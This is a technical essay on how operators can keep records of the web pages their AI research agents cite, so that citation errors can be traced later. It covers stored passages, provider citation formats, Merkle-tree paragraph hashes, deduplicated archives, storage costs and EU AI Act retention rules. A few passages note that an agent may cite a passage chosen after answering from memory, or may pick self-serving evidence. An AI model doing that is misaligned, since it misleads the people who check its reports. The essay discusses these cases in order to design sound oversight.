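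For a paywalled article, the operator needs a record of how much the agent could read. An agent without a subscription may receive only the opening paragraphs and cite the article for a finding further down. A copy of that partial page would show that the agent didn't receive the finding, but a complete copy from a subscriber's account would not. Copyright may limit how long the operator can keep either copy.

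A checker can run into the same failures when comparing a good stored copy with the live page. In October 2026, Zhang checked citations from ExpertQA, whose evidence passages date from 2023, against the cited pages. Among citations whose old passage supported the claim and whose page returned code 200, 21.9% seemed to have lost their support. Excluding unusable responses reduced the share to 5.8%. A checker who receives a refusal or an empty shell should therefore record that they could not read the live page, rather than that the page has changed.

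## Keeping only the cited passages

Settling a dispute over one lead level rarely requires the whole water-quality page. The operator can keep the paragraph with the figure and discard the rest, as long as the software saves that paragraph before anyone edits the page.

### How passage capture works

When the agent cites a page, the operator's software stores:

1. the claim, the page's address and the time of the reading
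2. the passage that supports the claim, word for word
3. some surrounding text, such as the neighbouring paragraphs and the headings above them
4. the passage's position, for example characters 4,210 to 4,395 of the extracted text
5. a hash of the whole extracted text

The whole-page hash is useful even though the operator discards the page. If the live page still matches the hash, the checker has everything the extractor produced, including the parts the operator didn't store.

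tianpan.co's *The Citation URL That Resolved*, a blog post for software developers, recommends a similar procedure. It advises storing the smallest span that contains the claim, because whole pages take up more space and include material the model never used. This is risky advice for the water page, where the smallest span might be "4 micrograms per litre" without the heading that identifies it as an average. The post also has the software fetch the passage when the agent cites it. As with full copies, it is safer to use the text the agent's tool has already returned.

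### What search services return

Many operators use a provider's search tool and can store only the source text it returns. Anthropic's page-reading tool provides the most, because customers can use the text and passage positions it returns to extract a passage with as many neighbouring paragraphs as they like.

The company's search tool returns much less. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, each citation contains the address, the title and up to 150 characters of the source, but no readable position for that text within the page. The rest of the content arrives in encrypted form, which the customer can't read but has to send back to continue the conversation. They could store it and have Claude quote from it later, though they would depend on Anthropic to decrypt it and on Claude to quote accurately.

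In an example from the documentation, Claude answers that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on 30 April 1916 in Petoskey, Michigan. The cited text, limited to 150 characters, gives the date but breaks off in a list of his professions, before any mention of Petoskey. A checker with only this record could confirm the date but not the town.

OpenAI returns the address and title of each cited page, along with two character positions that mark the part of the model's answer the citation supports. Because the positions refer to the answer, they don't help a checker find anything on the page. Parallel, another provider of web research for AI systems, uses the same format.

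Google's format is similar. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* lists only an address, a title and a domain for each web source, and the text it returns with a citation comes from the answer rather than the page. It provides source text only for other kinds of sources, such as a customer's own document collection. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* includes a sample response in which the model forecasts temperatures of 49°F to 55°F in Chicago on Saturday. The cited address is a Google search for the city's weather, which will show a different forecast a few days later.

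Perplexity's search interface returns a title, an address, a text snippet and sometimes dates, according to the documentation of TanStack, which makes software for connecting to it. The snippet is text from the source, but the search service returns it before the agent writes its claim, so it may not contain the sentence the agent later relies on.

| Interface | Source text a customer can read | What the positions refer to |
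|---|---|---|
| Claude, page reading | The retrieved text | The retrieved text |
| Claude, web search | Up to 150 characters per citation | None given |
| GPT, web search | None with the citation | The model's answer |
| Gemini, Google Search | None for web pages | The model's answer |
| Perplexity, search interface | A snippet per result | None given |

A customer who wants more can fetch pages with their own software. Anthropic lets developers give Claude the fetched text to cite, and the customer then already has the source.

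Downloading the cited pages afterwards may break a contract. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers from using the links in search-based answers to identify pages for crawling or scraping. A program that automatically downloaded every cited page would probably violate that rule. The terms let customers store the text of the answers for a few listed purposes, but a checker can't verify a citation using the model's own wording.

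### What a stored passage settles

A stored passage shows whether the agent misquoted a page or the page changed later. If the report gives the lead level as 4 and the stored passage gives it as 7, the agent made the error. If the report and the passage both give 4 but the live page gives 7, the agent copied the figure correctly and the page has changed since.

Software can do part of this check without a language model. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a system that first compares the agent's quotation with the stored text, character by character. If they differ, or if the text no longer matches its hash, the citation fails at once. Otherwise, the software tests whether the passage supports the claim. It passes the claim if the passage contains it word for word, or if

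|T(c) ∩ T(s)| / |T(c)| ≥ 0.5,

where T(c) is the set of different words in the claim and T(s) is the set in the passage. At least half of the claim's words must therefore appear in the passage. The designers chose this simple rule so that anyone can repeat the check and get the same result.

The first test is strict, but the second would miss the error on the water page because the software ignores one-character words, including single digits. Suppose the agent correctly quotes "Lead: 7 micrograms per litre" but claims "Lead is 4 micrograms per litre". Without the digits, four of the claim's five words appear in the passage, so the claim passes with 80%. Keeping the digits would not help much, because four of the six words would still match. Exact comparison is a good way to check a quotation, but a person or a language model should judge whether the quotation supports the claim.

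### What lies outside the passage

Suppose the stored passage reads "Lead averaged 4 micrograms per litre this year". The average excludes the northern district, where the pipes are oldest, but this is stated two paragraphs further down the page. An agent that reported 4 for the whole city misread the page, but the stored passage seems to support it. Storing one paragraph of surrounding text on each side would still have left out the exclusion.

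In the running example of 1,000 citations, 100 were misreported. If 15 of those errors depend on text outside the stored passage, a careless checker would attribute them to the page rather than the agent. A more careful checker would see that the passage is still on the live page and ask whether the qualification was also there when the agent read it. If 60% of the pages are unchanged, the checker can use the whole-page hash to confirm that it was there in about nine of the 15 cases. The stored record isn't enough to settle the other six.

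The method in *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) could measure how often this happens, although the paper studies the notes that agents keep about past conversations rather than web pages. Annotators judge each note twice, first seeing only the passages the agent cited. The second time, they also see up to 12 passages that a keyword search found in the earlier conversation, without knowing which ones the agent had chosen. If the search reached its limit and the evidence still seems insufficient, the researchers record the case as unresolved instead of counting it against the agent. An operator could try the same comparison on a sample of fully saved pages before deciding how much surrounding text to keep.

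A checker needs the complete page to confirm some claims. If an agent reports that the water page doesn't mention lead pipes, a stored paragraph can't confirm that, because another part of the page might mention them. Claims such as "the highest reading of the year" and "the only district above the limit" also require the complete page, because they depend on all the other readings.

### Pages the agent read but did not cite

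Passage capture saves only what the agent cites, so it keeps no record of the other pages the agent read. Suppose the agent read the city's page, which gave 4, and a state regulator's page, which gave 7 for the same year, and cited only the city. The stored passage would support the claim, but a checker would not learn that the agent had seen a conflicting figure. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should show such conflicts to the reader. It also calls for records that link each claim to its evidence, since ordinary logs list only actions and references. Passage capture provides those links but does not reveal the conflicts.

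AI agents often read pages they don't cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* estimates that Perplexity's Sonar and Google's Gemini each leave about three relevant websites uncited in a typical answer. The paper counts every site in a search log as relevant, so some of the uncited sites may have contributed nothing to the answer.

The logs may also be incomplete. For OpenAI's GPT-4o models, the estimated gap was only about 0.2 websites per answer, but the researchers suspect that the company had removed uncited pages from the logs, partly because 7% of the models' citations pointed to addresses missing from the logs. Either the logs omitted some pages that the models had read and cited, or the models cited those addresses from memory.

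The logged conversations date from March and April 2025. The list of consulted addresses that OpenAI now offers developers would show that the agent opened the regulator's page, but not what the page contained. An operator whose own software fetches the pages can do better by keeping a hash-only log of every page and storing passages only from the cited pages.

### Who chooses the passage

An agent that selects the passage to keep also selects the evidence others will use to judge it. This is a problem even if the agent is honest, because an agent that overlooked the northern district when it wrote its report will probably overlook it again when it picks the passage.

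The agent may also have answered from memory and picked the passage afterwards, a problem that *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes. The stored passage would then be genuine and would support the claim without being its source.

Software can choose the passages by a fixed rule instead of leaving the choice to the agent. For the water page, it could store every paragraph that mentions lead, along with the headings above it and any footnotes. That would keep the highest reading of 7 and a sentence about lead in the northern district, regardless of the agent's view of them. It would miss a qualification in a paragraph that didn't mention lead, such as "These figures exclude the northern district".

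Another option is to use a separate program. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which an agent must give the location of any evidence it proposes, and a verifier then retrieves the material from the recorded run. The system rejects a proposal without a usable location before considering its claim. Anyone who alleges a discrepancy must point to both sides of it. For web pages, an operator could also ask a second model to look for text that weakens the claim, though that model might overlook the same things as the first.

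Fixed rules also involve judgment, because somebody has to write them. In *Hearsay* (2026), AI examiners audited the records of other agents' work and cited excerpts as evidence. Software graded each citation by where the excerpt appeared in the record and ignored the examiner's description of it. The software located between 85% and 96% of the excerpts, so some quotations did not match the files they were attributed to. When two language models graded 100 of the citations, they agreed with the rules on 72% and 68% of them, but with each other on 90%. Classifying one group of lines differently would have changed 411 grades. The advantage of a rule is that critics can read it and apply a different one to the same material.

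Once the operator has discarded the full page, nobody can find out what another rule would have selected from it.

### Hashing each paragraph

The operator can also keep evidence of every paragraph without keeping its text. Suppose the extracted text of the water page has 64 paragraphs, p₁ to p₆₄. The software hashes each one separately:

hᵢ = H(0 ‖ pᵢ).

It then combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, as some timestamping services do, by hashing each neighbouring pair:

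H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash).

Six rounds of this reduce the 64 hashes to one, called the root. The 0 and 1 at the front prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a paragraph.

The operator logs the root. It is 32 bytes long, like an ordinary hash of the page, and changing any paragraph changes it. But with the root and a few other hashes, the operator can later prove that one paragraph was in the text the software hashed, without producing the other 63.

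Suppose the lead level is in paragraph 23. The checker hashes that paragraph and combines the result with six further hashes:

| Step | Hash supplied by the operator | Paragraphs covered after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paragraph 24 | 23–24 |
| 2 | Paragraphs 21–22 | 21–24 |
| 3 | Paragraphs 17–20 | 17–24 |
| 4 | Paragraphs 25–32 | 17–32 |
| 5 | Paragraphs 1–16 | 1–32 |
| 6 | Paragraphs 33–64 | 1–64 |

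If the final value equals the logged root, paragraph 23 is genuine. The six hashes take up 6 × 32 = 192 bytes. *Logical Relations for Formally Verified Authenticated Data Structures* (2025) explains that a standard proof of this kind contains only the item and the neighbouring hash at each level. If the operator changed a 7 in the paragraph to a 4, the paragraph's hash would change, and finding six other hashes that still led to the logged root would be practically impossible.

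*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) uses the same method for a paper on computer hardware. It puts more than 70 of the paper's claims under a single root, and a reader can check any one of them with seven hashes.

Trees can also be nested. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifying transcripts of conversations with language models, builds one tree for each conversation and another for the user's whole account. An agent's operator could combine the roots of all the pages in a run into one tree in the same way. For a run of 128 pages with 64 paragraphs each, proving one paragraph would take 6 + 7 = 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. When a user regenerates an answer, VCT adds a new branch and keeps the old one. A log of pages should also keep both versions when an agent reads a page twice, because the agent may have taken its figure from the earlier one.

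The software can't construct these proofs from the root alone, so before it discards the page, it must save either the six hashes for each cited paragraph or all 64 paragraph hashes.

An operator who only wants to show that a stored passage is unaltered can log an ordinary hash of the passage instead of using a tree. The tree is useful because its root also covers the paragraphs the agent did not cite. If a resident has an old copy of the paragraph about the northern district, a checker with all 64 paragraph hashes can confirm that the paragraph was on the page the agent's software received, even if the rest of the resident's copy is missing or damaged.

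A Merkle tree also lets the operator prove that a private or copyrighted page contained a particular paragraph without showing the others. *A forgery attack on the Block.co blockchain-based digital credential certification system* (2026) notes that checking a Merkle proof doesn't require the content of the other entries. An outsider might still recover a very short neighbouring paragraph by guessing its text and comparing hashes.

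### Finding the paragraphs that changed

If the operator keeps all 64 paragraph hashes, which take up 2,048 bytes, a checker can tell which parts of the page have changed. They extract the live page's text in the same way, hash each paragraph and look for each hash in the old list.

Suppose the city has inserted an advertisement after paragraph 10. The page now has 65 paragraphs, and the whole-page hash no longer matches. But all 64 old paragraph hashes still match paragraphs on the new page, and only the advertisement's hash is new. The check therefore still confirms that the cited sentence is on the page, word for word.

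This helps considerably in the running example, where the checker could explain about 60 of the 145 failed citations with whole-page hashes. The cited passage changed on only 5% of the pages, so for about 95 of the 100 misreported citations, the paragraph the agent cited would still match its hash, and the checker could attribute the error to the agent or its software. That leaves about 50 unexplained failures instead of 85. The operator would not have to store any text, but would have to record which paragraph each citation referred to.

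Paragraph hashes also help with missing context. In six of the earlier cases, the page had changed and the checker couldn't tell whether the qualification was there when the agent read it. If the qualifying paragraph's hash is in the old list, the paragraph was there. The hashes also make it easier to check a claim that the page doesn't mention lead pipes. If 63 of the 64 old paragraphs are still on the live page and none of them mentions lead pipes, only the missing paragraph could have mentioned them.

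The comparison must not depend on a paragraph's position. *MerkleSpeech* (2026), a system for tracing the origin of recorded speech, includes each segment's number in the data it hashes. If an operator did this for web pages, a new advertisement after paragraph 10 would renumber the next 54 paragraphs, and they would all seem to have changed. The number is also unnecessary, because the order of the hashes in a Merkle proof already determines the paragraph's place on the old page.

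A match can mislead if the surrounding text has changed. The line "Lead: 4 micrograms per litre" might stay the same while the year in the heading above it changes. The software should therefore hash headings as separate paragraphs, and the checker should look them up too. Each table row should include its column labels. The method also depends on splitting the text the same way every time. If a new version of the extractor joined two paragraphs, both would seem to disappear.

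If the cited paragraph has changed, its hash can't restore the old wording. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) reports recomputing the hashes of 7,230 pieces of stored text with no mismatches, but notes that consistent hashes don't show that anyone could restore the evidence after an update. A sensible compromise is to store the text of each cited paragraph with its headings, and only the hashes of the other paragraphs.

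## Deduplicated archives and the cost of storage

Keeping only the cited passages saves space but can lose a qualification that appears elsewhere on the page. An archive can also save space without losing anything by storing repeated content once.

### How a content-addressed store works

An ordinary archive gives each copy of the water page its own file name. A content-addressed store files content under its own hash instead. When the agent's software saves a page, it takes these steps:

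1. It divides the page into blocks, which may be whole files or smaller pieces.
2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of each block.
3. It looks for each hash in the store's index and saves the block only if the hash is missing.
4. It writes a record of the reading, with the address, the time and the hashes of the blocks in order.

The hashes in the record act as references. To rebuild the page, software fetches the blocks they point to and joins them together.

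The references also show when a page changed. Suppose the readings from January to March list the same blocks, and the April reading lists one new block. A checker who compares that block with the one it replaced will find that the lead level went from 4 to 7.

Each block's name is its hash, so anyone can check a block by hashing it again. The records still need a hash chain and an outside timestamp, as in any other log.

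Web archives that use the WARC format can deduplicate by writing a revisit record when a downloaded file has the same hash as an earlier one, instead of saving the content again. The record contains the time of the new download, can include the new headers, and gives the address and date of the earlier record that holds the content.

Another type of revisit record is used when the server replies that a page is "not modified", which also saves the download. Few servers give that reply, and each request takes time. Mansoor and colleagues assumed 150 milliseconds per request in their simulation but measured an average of 565 milliseconds on the live web.

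### Why one changing banner matters

Suppose the water page has a one-line notice that changes at every visit, and the operator keeps a 2 MB single-file copy from each of 30 visits. If the store treats each copy as one block, all 30 copies have different hashes, so the store holds 60 MB even though the copies differ by only one line.

A WARC file keeps the page's files in separate records, so a notice in the HTML changes only the HTML record, and the images, scripts and fonts get revisit records. HTTP Archive's *Page Weight*, a chapter in a yearly survey of the web, gives 22 KB as the median transfer size of a home page's HTML. At that size, 30 visits would need about 2.6 MB of storage.

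Smaller blocks can save more space, but cutting the copy every 8 KB works badly. If today's notice is 20 characters longer than yesterday's, everything after it moves by 20 characters, so every later block starts at a different point in the text and has a new hash.

Content-defined chunking avoids this by letting the content decide where to cut. A crude version would cut after every full stop, so that adding a word to one sentence left all the others intact. Real systems use a rule that works on any data:

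1. Software slides a small window, perhaps 48 bytes wide, along the data and computes a quick hash at every position.
2. It cuts wherever that hash meets a fixed condition, such as ending in 13 zero bits. This happens by chance about once in 2¹³ = 8,192 positions, so the chunks average about 8 KB.
3. It applies a minimum and a maximum length, to avoid tiny or enormous chunks.
4. It computes the SHA-256 hash of each chunk and stores the chunk if it is new.

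Each cut depends mainly on the bytes around it, so a longer notice moves the later cuts along with the text. The chunk with the notice changes, and perhaps the next one does too, but the rest keep the same hashes.

| What the store compares | New content per visit | Total after 30 visits |
|---|---|---|
| The whole single-file copy | 2 MB | 60 MB |
| Each file, as in WARC | 22 KB | 2.6 MB |
| Chunks of about 8 KB | 8 KB | 2.2 MB |

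These totals leave out the references. A 2 MB copy has about 250 chunks, and their hashes take up 250 × 32 = 8,000 bytes per reading, about as much as the new chunk. Chunks of 1 KB would reduce the new content to 1 KB but increase the references to 64,000 bytes. For this page, splitting the copy into chunks therefore has little advantage over WARC's simpler method. Chunking helps most with formats that put everything in one file.

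Chunking also requires the store to decompress each response first, because a small change near the start of a page can alter most of the compressed bytes after it. An operator who wants to keep the raw response's hash useful would therefore have to store the compressed HTML too.

### Caches shared between agents

Kim and colleagues deduplicate page states within a single task. When an agent's action doesn't change the page's address, their WEB$HELL interface stores a new state only if the page's content has changed. If the agent returns to an earlier state, the interface reuses that state's label.

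Suppose an agent opens the water page with 2026 selected, switches to 2025 in the date menu and then goes back to 2026. The cache will hold two states, but a log for a citation checker needs three entries, because the order of the visits could explain why the agent reported the wrong year's figure. WEB$HELL also keeps its cache only for the duration of a task, so an operator who wanted an archive would have to copy the states elsewhere.

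The agents in Yoon and colleagues' ArcticSwarm system share an on-disk cache that fetches each address only once per question. A record of such a run needs one copy of each page, a list of the agents that read it, and the text each agent received.

A cache organised by address can return old content, unlike a content-addressed store, where any change to a page produces a new hash. Chen and colleagues measured this staleness in commercial search services by asking them for public values that only rise, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain. They repeated the questions every 45 minutes for about three days. OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour behind the true value, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

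A record needs to show both when the page was fetched and when the agent read it. If a city corrects the lead level on its web page at 10 a.m. and that afternoon an agent reads a copy fetched at 9 a.m., a record with only the afternoon time would make the agent seem to have ignored the correction.

Agents also tend to return to the same content, which makes deduplication worthwhile. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) tests caches with a research agent that searches 3.2 million Wikipedia pages, divided into 21 million passages. A 1.34 MB cache could supply 73.8% of the passages the agent requested. A cache of whole articles needed nearly 100 MB to do about as well.

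This is encouraging for archives, but the test used one small model and a fixed encyclopedia. On the open web, the paper finds that ten domains supply 34% of search results, though it acknowledges this doesn't establish that different customers read the same pages.

### Repeated content in agents' own files

Operators may already be storing the same web text many times without intending to. Many agents run on a framework, a software library that manages the model's conversation and saves it to disk. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentFootprint, a benchmark that measures the data these frameworks leave behind, and reported results from 1,061 runs across eight frameworks.

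In the main task, an agent answered five questions about ten local documents of about 60 KB each and was told to reread some of the documents. All the frameworks used the same model and tools. Six answered every question correctly, and one of those, SmolAgents, saved nothing. The other five saved between 0.32 MB (CrewAI) and 5.10 MB (LangGraph) per task, a 15.7-fold difference.

The larger files did not always contain more information. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 3 on whether its files could reconstruct the conversation the model had received at each step. LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK both scored 3, though the SDK's files took up only 0.33 MB. CrewAI scored 1, so its files were small partly because they left information out.

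Much of the excess came from saving the whole conversation again after every step. In another test, an agent read the same 2 KB file 200 times. Saving the whole conversation after each reading would produce 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 copies of the file, or about 40 MB. LangGraph's saved data took up 323 MB, probably because it saves several times per reading.

The researchers then moved every piece of text over 1 KB into a compressed content-addressed store and left a reference in its place:

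| Framework | Saved per task | After deduplication | Reduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 5.10 MB | 0.50 MB | 10.3× | 3 |
| AutoGen | 2.49 MB | 0.07 MB | 32.7× | 3 |
| InfiAgent | 2.12 MB | 0.36 MB | 5.8× | 3 |
| Agno | 1.15 MB | 0.06 MB | 20.5× | 3 |
| LlamaIndex | 0.93 MB | 0.09 MB | 10.3× | 3 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.33 MB | 0.07 MB | 4.8× | 3 |
| CrewAI | 0.32 MB | 0.05 MB | 6.1× | 1 |

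The reductions come from unrounded figures for one of the three repetitions. All 310 files passed the restoration tests, and no framework's score changed.

Ordinary compression of the whole store would save even more space, shrinking LangGraph's files to about 0.04 MB, because it also reduces text that is almost the same, while a content-addressed store saves space only on exact repeats. But reading a single message would require decompressing the entire archive first.

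### Why the first measurement found no duplication

When Yu and colleagues first cut LangGraph's saved files into content-defined chunks, they found almost no repetition. They measured it with the duplication factor

D = total bytes / bytes in distinct chunks,

so D = 2 means that the average byte appears twice. The raw files gave D = 1.01, yet a compression program could shrink them 142-fold, which would be impossible without a great deal of repetition.

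LangGraph saves to SQLite, a database format that divides its file into 4 KB pages. A 60 KB document takes up about 15 of these pages, with headers and pointers in between. These interruptions fall at different points in each copy, so the chunks don't match and deduplication misses the repeated text.

Another cause was JSON, a common text format for structured data. JSON writes a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n, so a document inside a JSON message has different bytes from the original.

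The researchers therefore extracted each database entry and log line before cutting it into chunks, which gave D = 12.1 for the same store. They also tested both methods on artificial stores that held exactly five copies of everything. Chunking the raw files gave values between 1.6 and 2.4, and chunking the extracted content gave 5.0.

Web archive operators usually compress the records in a WARC file, so a backup program that splits the finished file into chunks may find few repeats even if the file contains the same page 30 times. The program has to decompress the records before it looks for repeats.

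### Whether the savings carry over to web pages

The large reductions may not carry over to web research, because agents in the main task worked with local files and had instructions to reread them. D was between 1.0 and 1.6 in two other sets of tasks, where agents corrected dates in a ledger or added up sales figures, so deduplication had little to remove.

A web agent's framework can still save the same text many times. If it saved its whole history after each of 100 pages, with 20 KB of text per page, it would write 5,050 page copies, or 101 MB, to preserve 2 MB of text. Many agents, however, shorten their history before it gets that long.

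But the framework creates this kind of repetition, so an operator who already stores each page once per reading has none of it to remove. That operator's savings depend on how often agents reread pages and how much content different pages share, and AgentFootprint measured neither.

### What it costs to keep 100 pages

A rough calculation for a report based on 100 pages shows how much difference the choice of record makes. It uses these sizes:

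- **Hash-only log.** An entry with the address, time, hash and a few details takes about 300 bytes, so 100 entries take 30 KB.
- **Cited passages.** If the report cites 40 passages and the operator keeps 2 KB for each, including the surrounding text, they take 80 KB. With a hash-only log of all 100 pages, the total is 110 KB.
- **Compressed extracted text.** The text of a typical page should compress to less than its HTML does, so 22 KB per page is a cautious estimate. The total is 2.2 MB.
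- **Full browser capture.** HTTP Archive gives a median of 2 MB for desktop pages other than home pages in July 2025, so 100 pages take 200 MB.

*Page weight & requests* (2026) gives a similar, more recent figure of 2.3 MB for the typical page and reports that a quarter of pages exceed 4.5 MB. The average page is probably larger than the typical one, so an actual archive would cost more than this calculation suggests. Research agents may also favour long pages. ArcticSwarm's pages averaged roughly 117,000 characters, which might compress to 30 or 40 KB.

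In September 2026, Amazon's S3 storage service charged $0.023 per gigabyte per month in its eastern US region for data that customers can retrieve at once. Keeping the full captures from one report for a year would cost

0.2 GB × $0.023 × 12 = $0.055.

The table gives the same calculation for all four kinds of record. The last two columns are for an operator who produces a million such reports a day and deletes nothing for a year.

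| Record | One report | One report for a year | Added per day | Monthly bill after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-only log | 30 KB | $0.000008 | 30 GB | $250 |
| Passages and log | 110 KB | $0.00003 | 110 GB | $920 |
| Compressed text | 2.2 MB | $0.0006 | 2.2 TB | $18,500 |
| Full browser capture | 200 MB | $0.055 | 200 TB | $1.7 million |

Storage costs matter little for a single report. In the deep research tests by Kim and colleagues, language model costs for three existing agents averaged between 9.7 and 13.7 cents per task. Storing a report's full captures for a year would add roughly 50% to that cost. Storing only compressed text would add less than 1%, so few operators could justify discarding the text to save money.

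Full captures become a serious expense at a million reports a day. The bill in the table is somewhat too high because it applies Amazon's rate for the first 50 TB to all the data. IBM has announced a flat rate of $10 per terabyte per month, including retrieval and transfers, for customers with at least 2 PB (2,000 TB). At that rate, storing a year's captures, about 73 PB, would cost $730,000 a month.

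Amazon's cheapest storage class, Glacier Deep Archive, would bring this down to about $72,000. But restoring a file from it takes hours, and Amazon charges for at least 180 days even if the customer deletes the file after 30.

At 64 paragraphs per page, the paragraph hashes for 100 pages take up 205 KB, nearly twice as much as the passages and the log together, and they don't compress because they look like random data. The combined record would still be about a seventh of the size of the full text.

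### How much deduplication could save

Deduplication probably saves only a modest amount of storage on the full captures for a single report. HTTP Archive's figures suggest that scripts, style sheets and fonts make up about 0.9 MB of a typical page, and pages on the same site often share these files. If the agent read five pages on each of 20 sites, the archive could store the shared files 20 times instead of 100. That would save 80 × 0.9 = 72 MB, reducing the total from 200 MB to 128 MB.

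The savings would grow with the number of reports, because the archive would store each version of a popular site's files only once for all its customers. If 90% of the bytes in the million-a-day case were already in the store, a year's captures would take up 7.3 PB instead of 73 PB, and the bill at IBM's rate would fall to $73,000 a month. The 90% is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the overlap between the pages that different agents read.

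Deduplication saves less space on extracted text because extraction has already removed most of what pages on a site share. An archive would still need only one copy of an unchanged page, however many times agents read it.

### Requests and indexes

AWS, the Amazon business that runs S3, charges for storage and also for requests, retrieval and data transfer, among other things. According to ITPro's *Costly cloud storage fees are pushing IT budgets to breaking point*, a 2026 industry survey found that fees made up 48% of what companies spent on cloud storage. The survey came from Wasabi, which sells cloud storage and has an interest in drawing attention to its competitors' fees.

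Request fees matter most for small records. Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, lists Amazon's price for saving objects as $0.005 per 1,000 requests. If an operator saves 100 log entries as separate objects, the requests cost $0.0005, about 60 times as much as storing the entries for a year.

Full captures have the same problem. At 71 files per page, 100 pages contain 7,100 files, and saving each one separately would cost 3.6 cents. Saving 25,000 chunks of 8 KB would cost 12.5 cents, more than twice the price of a year's storage. Packing everything into one large file requires only a single request.

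A store that packs blocks together needs an index to find them again. At a million reports a day, software would look up 25 billion chunks daily, or about 290,000 per second. If 90% of the chunks were repeats, a year's archive would still have about 900 billion different ones. With 32 bytes for each hash and 16 for its location, the index alone would take up about 44 TB. Comparing whole files instead would cut the lookups to about 82,000 per second, which is another reason to prefer WARC's method unless chunking saves much more space.

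Retrieval is cheap by comparison. Rebuilding a 2 MB page from 250 chunks would take 250 reads, which would cost a hundredth of a cent at the price Toor gives. A checker would notice the delay more than the cost, especially if some chunks were in slow storage.

### Deleting a shared block

Deleting one report's record is simple if it has its own copies of the pages. In a deduplicated archive, other records may need the same blocks. Deleting only the record leaves unused blocks in storage, but also deleting every block it listed removes evidence from other reports that share them.

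The usual solution is to count how many records refer to each block and delete the block when the count reaches zero. If a count is too high, the store keeps data the operator meant to delete, and if it is too low, the store destroys evidence that other reports still need. The software must also handle a new reading that refers to a block just as another program is about to remove it. Yu and colleagues left deletion out of their test store but advise operators to combine it with reference counts.

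An operator may have to delete a block that other records still refer to, for example because a page contained someone's private details and the law requires the operator to erase them. Reference counts don't help in this case. The operator should note in each record that refers to the block that it was removed deliberately, so that a checker doesn't mistake the gap for damage.

Some systems delete data by encrypting each record with its own key and later destroying the key. This conflicts with deduplication, because identical blocks encrypted with different keys no longer match. Separate salts cause the same problem.

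Sharing a store between customers can reveal what they read. If the store skips an upload because it already has the block, a customer who notices this learns that somebody saved the same content before. Yu and colleagues warn that an outsider could test guesses this way when the content is predictable. For a page like the clinic's, with only two possible versions, two attempted uploads might reveal a patient's result.

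They recommend a separate store for each customer. This protects private pages but gives up the savings from storing a page only once when several customers have it. An operator could reasonably use one shared store for public pages, such as the city's, and keep pages that require a login in each customer's own store.

### When a block is lost

As long as the record and all its blocks survive, a deduplicated archive gives a checker the same evidence as separate full copies.

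Suppose 10,000 records need the same block, and each stored copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being lost in a year. The expected number of damaged records is 0.01 whether the records share one copy or each have their own. If each has its own, a loss will almost always damage only one record, whereas losing a shared copy damages all 10,000 at once. With separate copies, the operator can also replace a damaged block with a copy from another record.

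The operator can use some of the saved space to reduce this risk. If one block replaces 30 copies, keeping three copies of it in different places still uses a tenth of the original space. The extra copies protect against failing disks but not against a mistaken reference count, which would make the software delete all three. A separate backup that keeps deleted blocks for a few more weeks would protect against that mistake, though it would also delay deliberate deletions.

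Revisit records have the same weakness. If an archive loses the WARC file with the original response, every later revisit record that points to it still has a time and a hash, but no page.

How much a lost block matters depends on its content. If a shared font file were lost, thousands of saved pages might look odd but would still be readable. If the lost block contained the lead level, the checker would have the full text of the rest of the page but only a hash for that part, as in a hash-only log.

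## How long records are kept and what limits them

Operators also delete records deliberately, to save money or to comply with a law or a contract. A record helps a citation checker only if it still exists when somebody questions the citation, so the retention period should depend on how late that can happen.

### When someone may question a citation

Software can check a report's citations within hours, when most of the live pages will be unchanged, so the record is mainly useful for showing which text reached the model. An editor or client may review the report weeks later, before publication, when some of the pages have changed. An auditor might pick a few reports from the past year. By then most whole-page hashes have probably stopped matching the live pages, so the auditor needs the saved text.

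A legal dispute can begin years after an agent reads a page. In England, people generally have one year to sue for defamation and six for breach of contract. If a consultancy sold a property developer a report giving the city's lead level as 4, the record of the water page could still matter in the sixth year.

The retention period should start when the report comes out, not when the agent reads the page. Suppose an agent reads the water page in January, the client publishes the report in April, and readers have a year to complain. If the operator deletes the record a year after the agent read the page, readers will still have three months to complain.

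AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* advises customers to keep debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. A saved web page could belong in any of these groups. An operator who treats it as debugging data will lose it before most editors or auditors have looked at the report.

### What the EU AI Act requires

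The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that writes about a city's water would not normally be classed as high-risk, but it could be if an employer used it to research job candidates.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logged events must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use.

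Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. RGPD's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* sets out this rule for providers, which develop a system or have it developed and offer it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the same rule for deployers, which use the system in their work. datenschutz-notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six months as a baseline for retention schedules, but Articles 19 and 26 both allow other laws, particularly on data protection, to set a different period.

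These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing the wording of the three articles:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

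A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For some Annex I products, the Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 if other EU laws protect people equally well.

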